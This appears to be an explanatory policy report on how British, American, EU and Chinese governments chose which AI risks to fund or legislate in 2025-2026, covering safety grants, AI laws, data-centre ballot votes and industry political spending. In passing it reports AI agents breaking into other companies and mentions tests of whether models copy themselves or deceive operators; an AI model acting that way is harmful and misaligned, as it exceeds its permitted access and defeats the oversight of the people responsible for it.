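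In July 2025 the institute started a larger programme, the Alignment Project, with £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. By February 2026 the project had chosen its first 60 grants and its funding had reached £27 million, partly because OpenAI and Microsoft had joined. Britain also funds related work through its Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which set aside £59 million for a programme on mathematical guarantees that AI systems will behave safely.

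Ministers told the House of Lords that they were investing £1.6 billion in Britain's own AI industry and hardware, about 60 times the Alignment Project's £27 million. The comparison shows that safety research is a small part of a policy mainly intended to produce growth. It doesn't measure how much the government cares about each aim, because chips and company shares cost more than research grants.

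Some of the £27 million came from companies whose products the research is meant to make safer, so counting it all as public money would exaggerate the government's contribution.

### The accord and the dialogue of September 2026

In late September 2026, within three weeks of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, the American government made two new agreements on advanced AI.

On 25 September, after President Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November.

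An incident channel is most useful for accidents, loss of control and cyberattacks. Suppose an AI agent from an American company breaks into a Chinese power company. Without a quick explanation, Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack by the American government. The channel would let the Americans explain what had happened, though Chinese officials would still have to believe them.

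Four days later, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", though it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

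Internal controls and auditors could reduce misuse and loss of control, for example by checking whether a company isolates its agents during tests. They could also help prevent a few insiders from seizing power with AI, if the auditors examine who can give a model secret instructions. But an auditor paid to check a company's safeguards has no obvious reason to look at translators' wages or biased mortgage decisions. An agreement between a president and six companies also does little to limit the power of the president or the companies.

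Gizmodo reported that on 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Choosing an intelligence chief suggests that the White House will treat advanced AI largely as a national security issue, as the renamed institutes already do.

### What keeps a risk on a government's agenda

A risk seems more likely to stay on a government's agenda if an existing department can take responsibility for it, officials can measure it, and reducing it serves the government's wider aims. Cyberattacks and biological weapons meet all three conditions. Britain's defence and interior ministries already worked on them. Researchers can measure how much AI adds to the risk by comparing how well people do a harmful task with an AI model and with only an internet search, a method the AI Safety Institute described in its early approach to testing.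 Reducing these risks also helps governments avoid seeming weak on national security.

Environmental harm became a higher priority for similar reasons. A French ministry was responsible for it, and engineers can measure how much electricity a data centre uses. By the New Delhi summit, the focus had shifted to energy efficiency, which appeals to countries that want cheap AI as well as those that want clean AI.

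Bias met the first two conditions. Britain had a department working on it, and researchers can measure whether facial recognition makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. Ministers dropped it from the institute's work anyway. In the United States, work on discrimination had become associated with the politics Trump campaigned against. Apparently, even a measurable risk that a government department already works on can be dropped if the people in power dislike the subject.

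By this reasoning, labour disruption should be a high priority, since governments have labour ministries, publish monthly employment figures and fear rising unemployment. *America's AI Action Plan* did ask the Department of Labor to study AI's effects on work. But the New Delhi declaration treats the subject almost entirely as a need for training. Retraining is compatible with adopting AI quickly, whereas a forecast of job losses might make voters want to slow adoption.

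It's hard to think of a department suited to dealing with concentrated power, since no ministry has the job of stopping its own head of government from using AI to stay in power. A competition authority can, however, investigate a company that dominates a market, which may be why market concentration was the only form of this risk in the Paris statement.

Loss of control fits this explanation worst. No department was responsible for it before 2023. Researchers can test whether a model can copy itself or deceive its operators, but they can't measure how likely it is to do so years from now. Warnings about it are also hard to reconcile with a policy of rapid growth. If these three conditions determined priorities, the British institute should have dropped loss of control along with bias, yet public funding for alignment research grew after the institute was renamed.

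One explanation is that the 2023 summit led to an institute that could take responsibility for the risk. The institute had hired scientists who wanted to study loss of control, and its promise of several years' funding survived a change of government. This suggests that advocates don't need to find a suitable existing department if they can persuade a government to create one while people are paying attention.

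Another explanation is that officials tied work on the risk to the government's aims. When the Challenge Fund opened, the government said the research would help remove "barriers to adoption". But ministers could have defended work on bias in the same way, since people are less likely to accept a hiring program they think is unfair. If officials can present work on almost any risk as good for growth, the third condition can't be used to predict which risks will remain priorities without some knowledge of what politicians already want.

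The conditions also don't explain when priorities changed. Loss of control was no easier to measure in September 2026 than it had been in New Delhi seven months earlier, but the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's warning had made it much harder for leaders to ignore.

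## How lawmakers choose which AI risks to act on

Government institutes can test an AI model, but usually only a law can make a company change one. By December 2026, lawmakers had acted against fake intimate images, biased hiring software and catastrophic misuse of frontier models (the most advanced at a given time). None of the laws in this table deals mainly with mass job losses or concentrated power.

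| Law | Main risk | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: banned uses | Everyday harms and misuse, such as social scoring and fake intimate images | In force since February 2025; ban on intimate images since 2 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Misuse and loss of control | In force since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Everyday harms, such as biased hiring and lending | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
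| California SB 53 | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control | Passed |
| California and Colorado rules on automated decisions | Bias and errors in decisions about jobs, housing and loans | Take effect on 1 January 2027 |
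| California SB 243 | Chatbots that harm children or encourage suicide | In force since January 2026 |
| US Take It Down Act | Intimate images published without consent, real or AI-generated | In force since May 2025; platforms' duty to remove images since May 2026 |
| China's rules on human-like AI services | Harms from AI companions, such as emotional dependence | In force since 15 July 2026 |

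California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. New York and Illinois have since copied it, according to the law firm WilmerHale's client briefing *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). The California law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, so mass job losses caused by AI would not count.

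Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following its voluntary code of practice, which names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind's framework covers the same four.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act. The National Law Review reported that the amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems and added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material. The bans took effect within five months, but the postponement delayed protection from biased hiring software by 16 months.

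### What makes a risk easy to legislate

Lawmakers can more easily turn a worry about AI into law when they can point to victims, a committee or council already handles the subject, voters notice the problem where they live, and someone has a remedy ready to copy. The table roughly compares four subjects.

| Condition | Intimate images | Data centres | Frontier-model audits | Concentrated power |
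|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victims | Yes | Yes, the neighbours | Few so far | Mostly in the future |
| An existing body in charge | Yes | Yes, local councils | Several rivals | None for the whole risk |
| Local cost | Sometimes, as in schools | High | Low | Low |
| Ready-made remedy | Remove the image | Refuse a permit | State laws to build on | Only partial ones |
| Result by December 2026 | American and EU laws | Dozens of local restrictions | State reporting laws; federal bills | No dedicated law |

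Intimate images meet nearly all the conditions. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas sponsored the Take It Down Act after a boy in his state used AI to make fake nude pictures of a teenage classmate. The act's requirement that platforms remove an intimate image within 48 hours was familiar, because platforms already removed pirated films when the owners complained. The House of Representatives passed the bill 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it, although he has opposed most regulation of AI.

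Too many committees could claim responsibility for audits of frontier models. Senator John Hickenlooper wants a new select committee on AI, but Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, told the Associated Press that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Senators still hadn't agreed in early December.

Yet three states have passed frontier AI laws even though lawmakers could point to few victims, so a risk doesn't need to meet every condition. A legislator who has already written a law can make up for a missing condition. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a seat in Congress in November and may try to turn that law into a federal one.

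Of these risks, concentrated power gives lawmakers the weakest incentive to act, because its most serious victims are in the future and lawmakers might have to restrain a leader of their own party. Parts of the risk still reach legislatures when they fall within an existing committee's jurisdiction. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) describes a letter in which 27 House Democrats warned 12 technology contractors of the Department of Homeland Security that their products could enable surveillance of whole communities "for profit and political power". One signatory hopes to lead the subcommittee that oversees the department.

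Labour disruption meets the first three conditions, since there are workers, labour committees and local layoffs, but it lacks a remedy that lawmakers trust. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard younger union members in Michigan worry about the careers they were starting. But he told the webinar that Mills describes, "I don't think we have a robust policy response set of answers yet". He suggested training and rules on AI-related layoffs, then conceded that officials would struggle to tell when automation had caused a layoff.

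Unions have had more success getting bills through legislatures than getting them signed. California's labour federation sponsored the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. The legislature passed it in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it as too broad. The bill would not have limited how many workers employers could replace with AI.

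Other harms may not need new laws. WilmerHale reports that Nathan Johnson, the incoming attorney general of Texas, has promised a 30-day audit of the state's consumer, competition and employment laws to find gaps that AI exposes. He can then use existing laws against the everyday harms they already cover.

### The vote against data centres

By spring 2026, before the midterms, at least 11 states had already proposed restricting or banning data centres, according to Bisnow, a property news site. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. MultiState, which tracks state laws, reports that local opponents turned to ballot measures after the veto.

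Mills reports that opponents of data centres won 40 of the 41 local contests on 3 November, with voters approving 27 measures against data centres and rejecting 13 proposals to help developers. Other counts cover 45 measures, because not everyone agrees on which to include.

Some ballot measures on data centers required a public hearing, some limited energy or water use, and at least six places voted for bans, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). One Kansas measure set a ten-year ban, which voters can reverse, on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. In the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard, about three quarters of voters supported a ban (Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*).

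The one exception was Harwood, a town of about 800 people in North Dakota, where construction of a large data centre had already begun. The Straits Times' *US midterms* describes a campaign by the mayor and local businesses against a measure to slow such projects. If the measure passed, the developer might have tried to remove its site from the town's boundaries, and the town would have lost the tax revenue. Voters in Harwood also considered local effects, but their concern was losing the data centre.

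These votes are weaker evidence of national demand than 40 out of 41 suggests. Of the successful measures, 21 were in Ohio, according to *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government. Measures tend to appear where opponents have already organised. In *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, Slade, Stockton and colleagues count only about 266,000 votes in total, roughly as many as people might cast in a single congressional district.

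But the opposition extends beyond those towns and across both parties. In the August survey that The Conversation published, 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community.

Slade and colleagues, who work for a pro-labour media organisation, also found at least 47 winning congressional candidates who supported a federal moratorium, 17 of whom took a seat from the other party. They don't say how many candidates who supported one lost, so the figures can't show whether the position won votes. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott froze new grid connections for data centres in August and still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who wanted to go further. Voters may have rejected him because he had welcomed the industry earlier, or for unrelated reasons.

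### Whether data centres bring other risks with them

A campaign against data centres could leave other AI risks untouched, because its remedies are specific to data centres. In March, AI companies signed a White House pledge that data centres wouldn't raise household electricity bills. Keeping that pledge would address a common complaint without making any model safer or protecting translators' jobs. OpenAI also plans to rebrand data centres as "AI compute campuses", according to an Axios report summarised in International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*.

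A moratorium could affect other risks indirectly by slowing the growth of computing power. Goldman Sachs estimated that short-term moratoria might affect about 45% of planned American data centre capacity. Slower growth would give lawmakers more time to prepare for loss of control or job losses, unless companies built elsewhere. Google has already announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia.

How politicians interpret the election results may matter more than what the measures do. In October, the telecoms expert Blair Levin predicted in Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026) that if Sherrod Brown won in Ohio and Abbott lost in Texas, other politicians would conclude that "the revolt against AI and data centers is real". Both happened. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews won a Senate seat with a technology programme that emphasised protecting children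 online, so a campaign against the industry could also include harms unrelated to electricity.

The bills awaiting the new Congress suggest that data centres haven't replaced the other risks so far.

| Proposal | What it would do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Let the government pause the deployment of risky models | Misuse and loss of control |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require incident reports and a way to shut down powerful models | Loss of control |
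| CLAIM Act (draft) | Make developers liable when AI does something that would be unlawful for a person | Misuse and accidents |
| AI LEAD Act | Classify AI systems as products | Everyday harms and accidents |
| Greg Casar's worker-protection plan | Protect workers from AI-related job loss | Labour disruption |
| Bernie Sanders' superintelligence bill | Permanently ban superintelligence | Loss of control |
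| Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's pause | Stop data centre construction nationwide | Everyday harms |

However, lawmakers introduced several of these bills before the midterms, so opposition to data centres can't have put them on the agenda by itself. The attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation also gave legislators strong reasons to act.

### What the new Congress can do

Democrats won both chambers of Congress and will take control in January 2027. WilmerHale counted 55 Senate seats and 256 House seats for them, with some races undecided. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least five Republicans would have to join every Democrat. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, which means every Democrat in that count plus 12 more senators and 34 more representatives.

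Those numbers make action more likely on risks that both parties recognise. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* gives children's online safety and chip export controls the best odds. Lawmakers may also act on catastrophic risk, since Cruz told the Associated Press that he hoped the parties could find common ground on it. Maria Cantwell, who is likely to replace him as chair of the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports.

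Another obstacle is that the White House has its own priorities for AI legislation. Its March framework asked Congress to protect children, limit electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Democrats could get laws signed more easily by working on those priorities, but the framework doesn't include loss of control or job losses.

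Democrats can investigate without Trump's signature. House committee leaders have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. But investigators also have other scandals to look into. Of the ten latest entries in Hendrix and Jackson's tracker on 1 December, eight concerned Nvidia, mostly its chief executive and whether its chips had reached China. One of the other two was about Google's treatment of schools, and the other was about the Homeland Security contractors. For a few weeks at least, Nvidia seems to have received more attention from Congress than the companies whose AI agents had broken into other firms.

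### What political money bought

Two rival networks of political groups, both with money from the AI industry, tried to influence who would write these laws. They mainly used super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife; investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic |
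| Money raised | $125m in the second half of 2025 | $80m, half from Anthropic |
| Aim | One national framework instead of state laws | Transparency rules, chip export controls, no override of state laws |
| Spending on Alex Bores' primary | About $8.2m against him | About $13.2m for him |
| General-election spending by late October | $7.4m | $1.1m |

Most of these figures come from election filings summarised in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). The total for Public First comes from *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News). Anthropic gave money to a nonprofit in the Public First network on the condition that it not spend the money on elections, so the $80 million isn't all campaign money.

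Leading the Future argues that a national framework would create jobs and help America beat China. Public First argues that the public needs safeguards and that a few billionaires shouldn't decide the future of AI. Both sides also have commercial interests. A single set of light rules would suit investors in AI start-ups, for example, while Anthropic may gain if competitors must match its safety spending.

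Bores, a New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, was Leading the Future's first target. The two networks spent $21.3 million on his Democratic primary, more than two fifths of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. He lost by about four points. The money may not have decided the result, because his opponent had the governor's support and a $10 million campaign financed by Michael Bloomberg. Bores said the attacks had "served to elevate the issue of AI".

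The networks then mostly avoided competitive races. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), Building the Future, a super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost to Andrews. Many of Leading the Future's other candidates won, but mostly in seats that were already safe. Democrats did so well in the election that it's hard to tell whether AI money helped or hurt anyone.

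These groups also had little reason to tell voters about AI risks. Leading the Future planned advertisements about the economy and immigration, copying a strategy that had worked for the cryptocurrency industry (Los Angeles Times, *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, 2026). But campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on general-election advertisements about data centres, almost all negative (International Business Times). That was more than three times what the two networks had spent on the primaries, and it probably did more to draw voters' attention to a particular AI harm.

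### The fight over state laws

Leading the Future's main aim is a national framework. This would depend on pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Supporters say companies can't follow 50 different sets of rules. Opponents reply that states are acting because Congress hasn't, and that a weak federal law could leave people with less protection than they have now.

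Supporters of federal pre-emption, which would override state AI laws, have lost the biggest vote so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an order threatening to withhold some broadband money from states with AI laws his administration considered "onerous". The White House asked Congress for pre-emption again in March 2026, but 26 attorneys general from both parties opposed it in September. WilmerHale considers a broad federal override unlikely in the new Congress.

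A narrower override is more plausible, and it would treat some AI risks differently from others. The FRONTIER Act, by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, would stop states from requiring incident reports and outside audits from AI labs. Trahan says it would let states keep their power over child safety, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute, finds the bill ironic because it was inspired by the California and New York laws it would partly override (The New Republic's *This Could Be the Biggest Issue of 2027*).

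If Congress passed the bill in that form, New York could still act against a chatbot that encouraged a child to harm himself, but it could no longer require a frontier developer to report that its agents had broken into another company. The federal government would take over most oversight of loss of control, while states would still handle most everyday harms. Americans would be safer from rogue agents only if federal officials used their new powers at least as firmly as the states would have used theirs.
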